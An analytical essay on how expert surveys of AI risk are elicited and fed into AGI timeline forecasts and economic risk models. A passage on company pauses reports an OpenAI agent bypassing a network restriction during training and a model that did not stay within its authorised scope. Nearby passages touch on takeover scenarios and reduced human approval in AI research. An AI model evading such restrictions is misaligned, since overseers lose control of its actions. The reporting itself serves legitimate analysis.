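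Much of that mismatch may arise because some experts answered only one of the two questions. A privacy specialist might name cyberattacks as a top concern without estimating their severity. The study's data are public, so an analyst could check whether experts who answered both gave higher probabilities to the risks they named as top concerns. That would be a better test of what concern means than comparing the two rankings.

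The study's average severity scores suggest one way false information can rank so high. The researchers numbered the five levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them, which treats every step between levels as equal. But the number of people harmed does not rise in equal steps. "Substantial" physical harm means up to 99 casualties, and "severe" means up to a million deaths. A risk certain to do substantial harm scores 3, while one with a 40% chance of catastrophe and a 60% chance of negligible harm scores 2.6, though it would kill vastly more people on average. False information scored 3.44, close to the 3.49 for dangerous capabilities, despite a much lower probability of catastrophe. If people answering a concern question think in similar steps, they will rate widespread moderate harm about as highly as a rare disaster.

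### Concern that assumes nobody acts

A rating can also be a warning about what will happen if people ignore a risk. Anna might rate engineered viruses an extreme concern because she expects governments to do nothing and so thinks an attack is coming. Ben might give the same rating because he thinks an attack would come if governments did nothing, even though he is fairly confident they will respond. A forecaster who treated Ben's rating as a prediction would overstate how likely he thinks an attack is.

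The Delphi study makes the assumption explicit by having experts estimate probabilities for both scenarios. When experts assumed mitigations, their probability of catastrophe was lower by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, and by about 9 for weapons and cyberattacks. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. No risk fell below 5%. The researchers kept the description of the mitigations short, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies. The largest falls may also have occurred only because the highest probabilities had the most room to drop.

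To turn the two answers into one forecast, a modeller needs the probability that the mitigations happen:

P(catastrophe) = P(mitigation) × P(catastrophe, given mitigation) + P(no mitigation) × P(catastrophe, given no mitigation)

For dangerous capabilities, a modeller who thinks mitigation is 90% likely gets an overall probability of 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 21.5%, or about 13%. One who thinks it is only 10% likely gets about 21%. The experts gave the two conditional probabilities but not the chance of mitigation, which is a political question that AI specialists may not be the best people to answer.

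*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also shows how much a condition can matter. Its March 2026 question was about the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment resulting from "unimpeded AI development", and the median answer from 89 attendees after the Harvard event was 70%. An attendee who gave that answer but expected governments to impede development might well think the actual chance of disaster was much lower. The survey had separate questions about how confident people were in their estimates and whether reducing the risk should be a priority. The 96% who agreed it should be a priority included many whose probabilities were below the median, so whether people wanted action would have been a poor guide to their estimates.

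### Turning words into numbers

"Substantial concern" is harder to convert into a probability than "likely", which at least refers to one. But readers can interpret even likelihood terms differently from how they were defined. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines the likelihood terms in its reports by numerical ranges, so that "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked people to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and give the probability they thought each term conveyed. Their answers differed significantly from the official ranges, even when they had the ranges available.

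*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, extended the research to 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to a summary for an IPCC meeting (2016), the public in every sample read the terms as much closer to 50% than the scientists intended. The experiment also randomly assigned some participants to see the number beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and this format worked much better.

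An analyst who converts survey answers into probabilities is in the same position as those readers, except that nobody has defined "extreme concern" in numbers. Interpreting answers as closer to 50% than respondents meant would be especially harmful for rare catastrophes. If a respondent means one chance in a thousand and the analyst interprets her answer as 20%, the estimate is 200 times too high.

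Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics in which 36% of 327 respondents agreed that it was "plausible" for AI decisions to cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. One person may call a 1% chance plausible while another would not use the word below 20%. The 36% is the share of respondents who agreed with the statement, so a forecaster can't treat it as anyone's probability of catastrophe.

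AI Impacts attaches percentage ranges to the answer options in some of its other questions. When it asked whether an argument for an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct, one option was "even chance (41-60%)". Adding such ranges to the concern question would turn it into a question about likelihood and lose whatever else a concern rating measures. The ranges would also be too coarse for catastrophes. The lowest one AI Impacts used in 2023, for a question about whether AI could explain its decisions, was "very unlikely (<10%)", which would group a 5% chance of extinction with a one-in-a-million chance.

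### Asking about very small probabilities

Asking for a number avoids the problem with words, but people often struggle to give one. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes trying several methods with medical specialists who were estimating probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. The specialists were uncomfortable marking their answers on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1, and when they had to put several probabilities on the same line, they tended to space the marks neatly. They also struggled to imagine a hundred patients with particular characteristics, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. A third method, which uses lotteries with known odds to infer how likely someone thinks an event is, produced choices that were hard to imagine or unethical. AI researchers asked to picture a hundred futures in which machines surpass people have even less experience to draw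 on.

The format of a question can change the answers enormously. Ezra Karger, a researcher on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 existential risk forecasting tournament, describes a survey of several hundred members of the public in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. They gave a 2% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their known probabilities and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for any cause.

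The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. With a population of eight billion, the expected number of deaths would fall from 160 million to about 270. A cost-benefit analysis could justify almost any precaution using the earlier answers but very little using the later ones, though the respondents had received no new information about AI.

The smaller numbers are not necessarily right. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the lowest of their examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Those people may have meant only that the risk was very small, in which case one in 30 million was no more a considered estimate than 2%. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a post about the tournament's results, suggested that expressing answers as odds might affect them even with few examples, because people usually see percentages used for fairly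 likely events and odds for very unlikely ones, such as winning a lottery.

Examples can also push an estimate up. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she revised her answer to one in 70,000. Karger gave the true figure as about one in 50,000. This is only one example, and Karger said that his team did not yet know what worked best. Unlike deaths from stings, extinction by AI has no known rate to check estimates against.

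Karger also recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast that she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%. That is close to the 16.2% mean among AI researchers who answered the general extinction question in 2023. Khan would probably give a low concern rating, given how she describes her view, even though her estimate would put her among the alarmed.

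Grace and colleagues accept that examples of rare events might lower their own respondents' estimates, though they think technical training may make the effect smaller. They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. If inexperience with small probabilities were inflating the answers, one might expect these respondents to give lower probabilities. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about its risks, so this is only weak evidence against inflation.

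### What a usable survey would ask

A forecaster who wanted to use researchers' concern about engineered viruses would need answers to several narrower questions, all from the same people:

1. What is the probability that, by the end of 2035, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills more than a million people?
2. What is the probability that such a virus kills more than 100 million people by the same date?
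3. What would both answers be if governments required all DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and how likely is it that governments will do so by 2030?
4. If a virus killed more than 100 million people, how likely is it that AI research would stop for at least a year?
5. How much priority should governments give to preventing such an attack, compared with what they give it now?

Asking about two death tolls separates the probability of an attack from its severity, and the fixed date lets readers calculate a yearly risk. The third question distinguishes a warning from a prediction, and timeline forecasters need the answers to the fourth. In the fifth, respondents can call for action without inflating their probabilities.

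Asking all this about eleven scenarios would exhaust most respondents, so AI Impacts could give each person a single scenario, as it already does with some other topics. If the 1,345 people who answered the concern question in 2023 had been divided equally, each scenario would have had about 122 respondents, which is within the range of the Delphi study. AI Impacts could also show half the respondents the known probabilities of a few rare events before they answer. This would show whether AI researchers' 5% estimate is any steadier than the public's 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute had not tried this on experts when Karger gave his interview.

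## What timeline forecasts assume about catastrophe, pauses and regulation

A researcher who fears that someone will use AI to start a pandemic has a reason to expect AI research to slow down or stop, but most published timelines don't account for that possibility. Some surveys tell respondents to ignore such events, and many modellers extend past progress without considering what might interrupt it.

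### Dates that hold only if nothing stops the research

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to forecast HLMI dates assuming no "major negative disruption" to science. This clearly excluded a nuclear war or a pandemic that closes laboratories, but it was less clear whether it excluded regulation. A treaty against training larger AI models would leave biology, physics and most of computer science running, and respondents who wanted the treaty would be unlikely to call it negative. Some respondents may therefore have allowed for a ban while others assumed that governments would not regulate AI, and the 2047 date averages over both.

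The survey's milestones also don't depend on what companies choose to build. For the 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not any laboratory would want to. The HLMI question likewise concerns feasibility, not adoption. Under these definitions, a company that could build such a machine but decides against it has still reached the milestone. A pause can still delay the milestone, because a company that stops training models now may not know how to build the machine in ten years.

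In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) separately whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100 and, if so, when. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and would count AGI as existing once most panellists agreed that it did. According to the institute's June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

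The remaining 20% could include a war, a treaty or an AI disaster as well as technical failure. Quoting 2050 as the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI ignores that 20%. If one person had given both median answers, their unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. It would reach 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, some time after 2050.

### The AI Futures Project

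The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and AI research by 2027. In one ending, AI destroys humanity by mid-2030. The group later replaced the model behind those dates with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later, mainly because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, and says that the model accounts for power shortages, data centre delays and limited chip supply. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) notes that the new forecast doesn't estimate when AI might destroy humanity.

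The group has revised its dates several times since. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of estimating that date, from companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. The update's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they include possible delays from a shortage of electricity but not from a decision to stop.

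The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. Five days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, which it defines as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

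The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but the forecasters call for one in the same post. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system do what people intend. If companies followed this advice, the assumption would be false and nobody could score the forecast as right or wrong. In *AI #194*, Zvi expects some critics to still treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that the forecasters were wrong. That would be unfair even without a slowdown, because events should come later than a well-calibrated median about half the time.

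Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under different diplomatic or investment scenarios. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* partly does this by describing a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, so readers still have to estimate the probability of a slowdown themselves. If a reader thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown strong enough to rule out full white-collar automation before 2028, the group's range of 35% to 65% for that automation falls to about 26% to 49%.

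### What trends and compute models take for granted

Forecasts that extrapolate from trends make implicit assumptions about disruption. A forecaster who extends the growth since 2019 in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete assumes that money, chips, electricity and legal permission will continue to be available much as they have been since then. Because that period includes the Covid-19 pandemic, which did not stop AI research, the trend allows for disruptions of that size but not for anything much worse.

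Sarma and colleagues rate the growth of computing power as one of the more robust signals because it follows from the economics of hardware. But they note that computing power is necessary for capability, not sufficient, and that extrapolating performance from it assumes today's methods and tests will continue. The growth also depends on politics, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and a war there would break the trend however much companies were willing to pay.

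Lifland and colleagues used several such methods in November. One extends recent growth in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose worthwhile experiments, linearly and gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how the forecasters treat uncertainty. Another extends staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work and gives mid-2028. A third keeps only the runs of the group's own simulation that match METR's findings and gives a median of February 2027. These dates differ by over a year because the methods treat technical progress differently, but a pandemic or a moratorium would make all of them too early.

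The technical assumptions are also open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic may have sped up partly by giving its researchers more computing power for experiments, an explanation METR did not rule out. He cites a model in which having twice as much of that computing power as the trend predicts makes progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. He also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or how many colleagues they would give up to keep the latest AI, and from their answers he calculates a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

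If Tadepalli is right, superintelligence will probably take longer than Lifland and colleagues expect, for reasons unrelated to any disaster or law. These technical disagreements affect a forecast for the next few years much more than a modest allowance for catastrophe would. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in response to METR's estimate. Over longer periods, though, even a small yearly risk of catastrophe adds up.

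### Correcting a forecast for the chance of a halt

If HLMI arrives at a constant yearly rate *r*, and an event that permanently halts AI research occurs at a constant yearly rate *h*, the chance that neither has happened by time *t* is e^(−(r+h)t).

For HLMI to arrive in a short interval *ds* around some time *s*, neither event can have happened before *s*, and HLMI must then arrive. The probability of this is r × e^(−(r+h)s) × ds. Adding up all the intervals from zero to *t* gives the chance that HLMI has arrived by then:

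P(arrival by t) = r/(r+h) × (1 − e^(−(r+h)t))

The fraction r/(r+h) is the chance that HLMI comes before the halt. The part in brackets is the chance that one or the other has happened by time *t*. Setting the whole expression to 50% and solving for *t* gives the median:

median = −ln(1 − (r+h)/(2r)) / (r+h)

This median exists only if *h* is smaller than *r*. Otherwise, a halt is at least as likely as HLMI each year, and the chance that HLMI has arrived never gets above 50%.

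The table uses an arrival rate of 0.10 a year. All the rates are illustrative and come from no survey.

| Yearly rate of a permanent halt | Chance of HLMI within ten years | Median wait | Chance that HLMI ever arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 6.9 years | 100% |
| 0.02 | 58% | 7.6 years | 83% |
| 0.05 | 52% | 9.2 years | 67% |

A halt rate of 0.05 is very pessimistic. If HLMI did not come first, research would have a 39% chance of stopping for good within a decade. This rate moves the median by only a little more than two years. Its main effect, shown in the last column, is that a third of possible futures never reach HLMI. Readers cannot see this if a forecaster publishes only a median year.

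Answers about extinction suggest a far lower rate. In 2023, AI researchers' median estimate was a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years. That is about 0.05% a year if spread evenly, which would lower the ten-year chance in the first row only from 63.2% to 63.1%.

Even that correction is probably too large, because many of the catastrophes these researchers fear, such as a machine taking control once it can outperform people at everything, would come after HLMI and so could not delay it. Someone can therefore consistently expect HLMI soon and think extinction likely. The harms that matter for the date are those that could come first, such as an engineered pandemic, a war over chips or a political backlash after an accident.

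These earlier harms affect slower timelines more. The pooled 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 24 years, equivalent to a constant arrival rate of about 2.9% a year. Adding a 0.5% yearly chance of a permanent halt would move the median to about 26 years and leave roughly a 15% chance that HLMI never arrives.

The formula can also test whether the missing instruction to assume undisrupted science explains the late date for FAOL, whose pooled forecast in 2023 reached 50% only after 93 years. If HLMI and FAOL are really the same event, the risk of a halt would have to be about 2.9% a year, roughly the same as the arrival rate, to move the 50% date from HLMI's 24 years to 93. Respondents would have to see about an even chance that AI research stops forever before machines can do every job. Very few of them can believe that, so the missing instruction explains at most a small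 part of the gap.

Real rates are unlikely to be constant or independent, because more capable AI makes both HLMI and a serious accident more likely, and governments may step in only when HLMI looks close. A careful model would let *h* rise with AI's abilities, making halts most likely just before the forecast date.

A temporary pause needs a different correction because it delays HLMI without preventing it. With an arrival rate of 0.10 and no permanent halts, a two-year pause starting in the third year would move the median from 6.9 to 8.9 years and lower the ten-year chance from 63% to 55%. That ten-year chance is close to the one in the bottom row of the table, but after forty years the chance of HLMI is 98% with the pause and 67% with the yearly risk of a permanent halt. The pause might delay HLMI by less than two years if chip factories kept running, since companies would restart with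 more computing power than they had when they stopped.

### Concern as evidence, and concern as a cause

Experts' concern might affect when powerful AI arrives by changing what companies and governments do. It might also be evidence of how soon powerful AI is technically possible, but this claim has little support. A person can be extremely concerned about deepfakes without expecting any new capability. Between the 2023 and 2024 AI Impacts surveys, researchers' concern about false information fell slightly, while the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier.

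Concern about AI takeover is more closely tied to capability, but it is often based on evidence that forecasters already have. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that warnings from AI safety specialists became much more urgent in November, and names METR's report as the most influential new evidence. If a forecaster has already changed her dates because of the report, changing them again because the specialists are alarmed counts the same evidence twice.

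Expert alarm would be more informative to a forecaster if it came from people who had seen evidence she had not. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it was proprietary. Concern among people who saw the full data could therefore give outsiders information that the report lacks. Even then, asking them for a date would be more useful than asking how worried they are.

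The claim that concern delays AI is testable. If it is true, companies would stop training runs, hold back models or accept limits on how fast they develop AI, and progress would be slower than it would otherwise have been. Companies have already taken such steps on a small scale.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models and held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed a network restriction during training, and the Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing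 the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

In the same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating the pace of development, first within the industry and then internationally. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Amodei has since written a second part with five elements he wants in AI legislation, and OpenAI now allows some form of embedded evaluators. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Evaluators can warn that development is going too fast, but their presence alone does not slow it.

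AI companies have kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the same week forecasters were reacting to METR's report. Zvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 26 November, so shelving its predecessor kept a new flagship from the public for only weeks. METR's estimate for Anthropic is for October, after the company's summer pause. A company that works at twice its former pace but stops for two weeks still makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 23 months.

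The pauses therefore show that companies will interrupt their work, but give little reason to move a timeline by more than a few weeks. They followed security failures, so they may be better evidence of how companies respond to an incident than of how they respond to general worry. How fast the companies would have moved without the pauses is unknown and can't be inferred from release dates.

A better test would need a measure of progress chosen in advance. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to help pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If companies agreed to slow down and did so, their models' perplexity should fall more slowly than before, and more slowly than at companies outside the agreement. But base models have not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so a pause like OpenAI's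 in August could delay the finished product without changing the base model's perplexity.

### Forecasts that change the date

Publishing a timeline forecast can also change how fast AI develops. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and signal that regulation is urgent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may discourage investment or make people complacent. Chipmakers treated Moore's law as a target because any company that missed the expected date would fall behind its rivals.

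Urgent regulation doesn't seem to belong among the things that speed up AI. A government that expects superhuman AI researchers next year might fund them, but it might also restrict them. Lifland and colleagues hope that their short timeline will lead to a pause. But they also write that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself, which gives a government worried about rivals a reason to hurry.

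*AI 2027* warns about where uncontrolled development could lead, but it has already been cited in discussion of competition between countries. US Vice President JD Vance referred to it in a May 2025 interview when discussing the AI arms race with China, according to HotNews.ro, which relayed a report from The Guardian. The reference shows that forecasters can't control which lesson politicians draw from their work, though it doesn't show that the forecast changed American policy.

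Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that competition pushes AI companies to hand AI research over to AI agents, because each step that still needs a person holds up the rest. Anthropic found that its Claude sessions spent around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so without the waiting they could in principle finish in a fifth of the time. A company that insists on human approval gives up much of that gain, and the loss looks larger if it believes a rival is a year from automating research completely. Pistillo and colleagues quote an expectation within the industry that an early advantage at that stage could grow into a lasting lead.

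A short timeline can therefore both speed up research and make a halt more likely, and the two effects can nearly cancel out in the forecast. Suppose, again with illustrative rates, that publishing a short timeline attracts enough investment to raise the yearly arrival rate from 0.10 to 0.12, and alarms governments enough to add a 0.02 yearly chance of a permanent ban. The chance of HLMI within ten years would rise only from 63% to 65%. An analyst who looked only at that figure could miss that the chance of HLMI never arriving had risen from zero to 14%.

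## How impact forecasts and risk models use expert judgement

Economists and risk modellers who forecast AI's effects treat the chance of a catastrophe in different ways. Some leave it out. Others put a single probability into an equation, build one up from the steps an attacker would have to complete, or ask experts for separate forecasts under slow and rapid progress. These methods use expert judgement at different points in the calculation, and they often produce a final number that no expert gave.

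### A forecast with no term for catastrophe

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2025) estimates how much AI will raise productivity over ten years. He models the economy as a collection of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper, and applies a version of Hulten's theorem: the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on each. For example, if AI affected 5% of tasks and cut their cost by 14%, productivity would rise by 0.7%. Acemoglu estimates that it will rise by no more than 0.66% over the decade.

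Neither number in that multiplication can represent an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, so the modelled risk is zero. The omission could matter a good deal because the forecast gain is so small. A 1% chance of a disaster that halved output would be an expected loss of 0.5%, about three-quarters of the gain. The same risk would barely change a forecast that AI will double output.

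In Acemoglu's defence, the AI he describes may be too limited to cause such a disaster. It saves some money on one task in twenty, whereas many of the catastrophes that worry AI researchers involve far more capable machines. His assumptions make a low risk plausible, but the risk isn't zero, because people can misuse AI that doesn't outperform humans at everything.

Acemoglu considers one kind of harm from AI, new tasks that manipulate people. According to *contra acemoglu on ai*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, he estimates from studies of social media that such tasks could raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by 0.72%. The critique objects that he gives no reason to expect AI's harms to resemble those of social media, and notes that he leaves gains and losses from new tasks out of his final productivity figure. If he is right that these tasks raise GDP while lowering welfare, a forecaster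 who measured only output could record false information and manipulation as benefits, even though they were the most common serious concerns among AI researchers in 2023 and 2024.

The model also leaves out some of AI's largest possible benefits. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), an economics blog's review of the working paper, criticises Acemoglu for excluding gains from better science because they may not arrive within ten years. The reviewer would call the paper misleading, even if its wording was defensible, if many of those gains came in years 10 to 15. Harms that arrived in year 12 would make it misleading in the same way. Because the model omits both extremes, a reader can't tell whether its forecast is too high or too low overall. It is best read as a forecast of productivity if AI makes existing tasks cheaper and does little else.

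### A catastrophe inside a growth model

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, each year of use raises consumption by *g*, which he sets at 10%, and carries a probability *δ* of extinction. Another year is worth the risk as long as the growth it brings exceeds the expected loss of life, so society should stop when

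v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because official valuations put a year of life at around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. The ratio rises as people get richer.

Jones tries extinction risks of 1% and 2% a year, and says these values are "completely made up". At 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should continue until the value of life has risen from 6 to 10. Jones first assumes log utility, meaning that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold for the value of life to reach 10, which takes 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction during that time. At 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on.

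The optimum switches between these two answers at an annual risk of 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Just below that, the optimal period is short, at less than seven years for a risk of 1.5%. At 0.5% it is 140 years, and the total chance of extinction reaches 50%. If a modeller replaced Jones's invented 1% with a lower estimate from experts, the resulting plan would therefore be more likely to end in extinction, because society would take the smaller risk for much longer.

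The result depends just as heavily on γ, which AI experts can't supply. Economists use this parameter to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Raising γ from 1 (log utility) to 2, with the same 1% yearly risk, cuts the optimal period from 40 years to 4.5 and the total risk from 33% to 4%. With a γ of 3, the optimal period is 2.4 years.

In a second model, Jones calculates the highest extinction risk worth accepting instead of assuming a level of risk. Society faces this risk only once, when it adopts the AI. The table gives the cutoff for an AI that raises yearly growth from 2% to 10%.

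| γ | Cutoff if death rates stay the same | Cutoff if AI halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Survey answers are easier to use here, because a reader can compare them with the cutoff afterwards. In 2023, AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' general extinction question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. With a γ of 2 and unchanged death rates, both are above the cutoff, the median by 0.1 percentage points. If AI halves death rates, both are far below the cutoff. No cutoff in the table lies between 5% and 16.2%, so the choice between median and mean, which matters a lot elsewhere, doesn't change any of these decisions. It would matter in a more extreme case that Jones considers, where AI immediately makes consumption infinite. With a γ of 2 and unchanged death rates, the cutoff is then 7.1%, which is between the median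 and the mean. It is this low because well-being has an upper limit when γ is above 1, even if consumption is infinite.

The comparison is rough because AI Impacts' question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and it doesn't ask respondents to assume that AI will bring 10% growth. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's risk is the same in both cases. Many people think risking extinction is much worse, and adopting that view would lower every cutoff.

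Giving more weight to the future can make the model more or less cautious, depending on whether AI lowers death rates. In the case of infinite consumption, with a γ of 2, Jones finds that discounting the future less lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same. If AI halves death rates, the cutoff rises from about 30% to 91%, because future people, who would live longer, count for almost as much as those alive today. Nearly every expert's risk estimate is below 91%, so a reader who accepted that cutoff would adopt the AI whichever of those estimates they used.

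### How much prevention is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He cites the medians of 5% and 10% from the 2023 AI Impacts survey as evidence that experts take the danger seriously. His own baseline is 1%, and he considers values from 0% to 2%, a range he calls relatively conservative.

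Jones's 1% may not be a discount on the survey, although it looks like a heavy one, because he needs the risk for roughly the next decade and the survey's extinction question has a 100-year limit. Spread evenly over the century, the median answer of 5% and the mean of 14.4% come to about 0.5% and 1.5% a decade, on either side of his 1%. His figure is a discount only if much of the century's danger falls in the next ten years. Jones also introduces the 1% as a benchmark for two decades but later applies it to one, which doubles the yearly risk.

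US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than the yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. Whether anyone should spend that much depends on what the money achieves. If *s* is the share of income that goes to prevention, the best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

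Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is again a multiple of yearly consumption, but now covers all of a person's remaining years. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8%. In the full model, Jones assumes that half the risk is removable and that spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

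| Assumption changed | Optimal spending, share of yearly GDP |
|---|---|
| None (risk of 1%) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

At a risk of 0.1%, the best amount to spend is nothing. But the assumptions about effectiveness matter as much as the risk does, and AI Impacts doesn't ask about them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* provides some evidence on effectiveness, since its experts lowered the probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities from 21.5% to 12% when they assumed practical mitigations. That 44% fall is close to the half that Jones considers removable. However, the experts didn't estimate what those mitigations would cost, so their answers can't show how much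 a given budget would reduce the risk.

Jones tests his conclusion by running the model ten million times with randomly chosen parameters. When he draws the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is zero in a third of the runs. When he widens the range to 0% to 10%, whose midpoint happens to equal the survey's median of 5%, optimal spending averages 20.7% of GDP and is zero in 12.8% of the runs. A fivefold increase in the average risk therefore raises average spending about two and a half times. In both versions, most runs justify spending at least 1% of GDP, so a policymaker could accept that conclusion without deciding which experts to believe.

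Drawing the risk from a uniform distribution is also a judgement, because it makes a risk between 1.8% and 2% exactly as likely as one between 0% and 0.2%. A forecaster who found 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% about equally plausible would put far more weight near zero, and many more of her runs would end with no spending.

### Building up a risk from its steps

Few people who give a 5% chance of extinction can explain how they arrived at that number. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) instead ask experts about smaller events and calculate the overall risk from their answers. They have tested the method mostly on cyberattacks, where experts can draw on past incidents.

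The modellers first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their lists for cybercrime produce 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence systems, and keep a small representative set. For each scenario they need the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They usually break the chance of success down by the steps an attacker has to complete.

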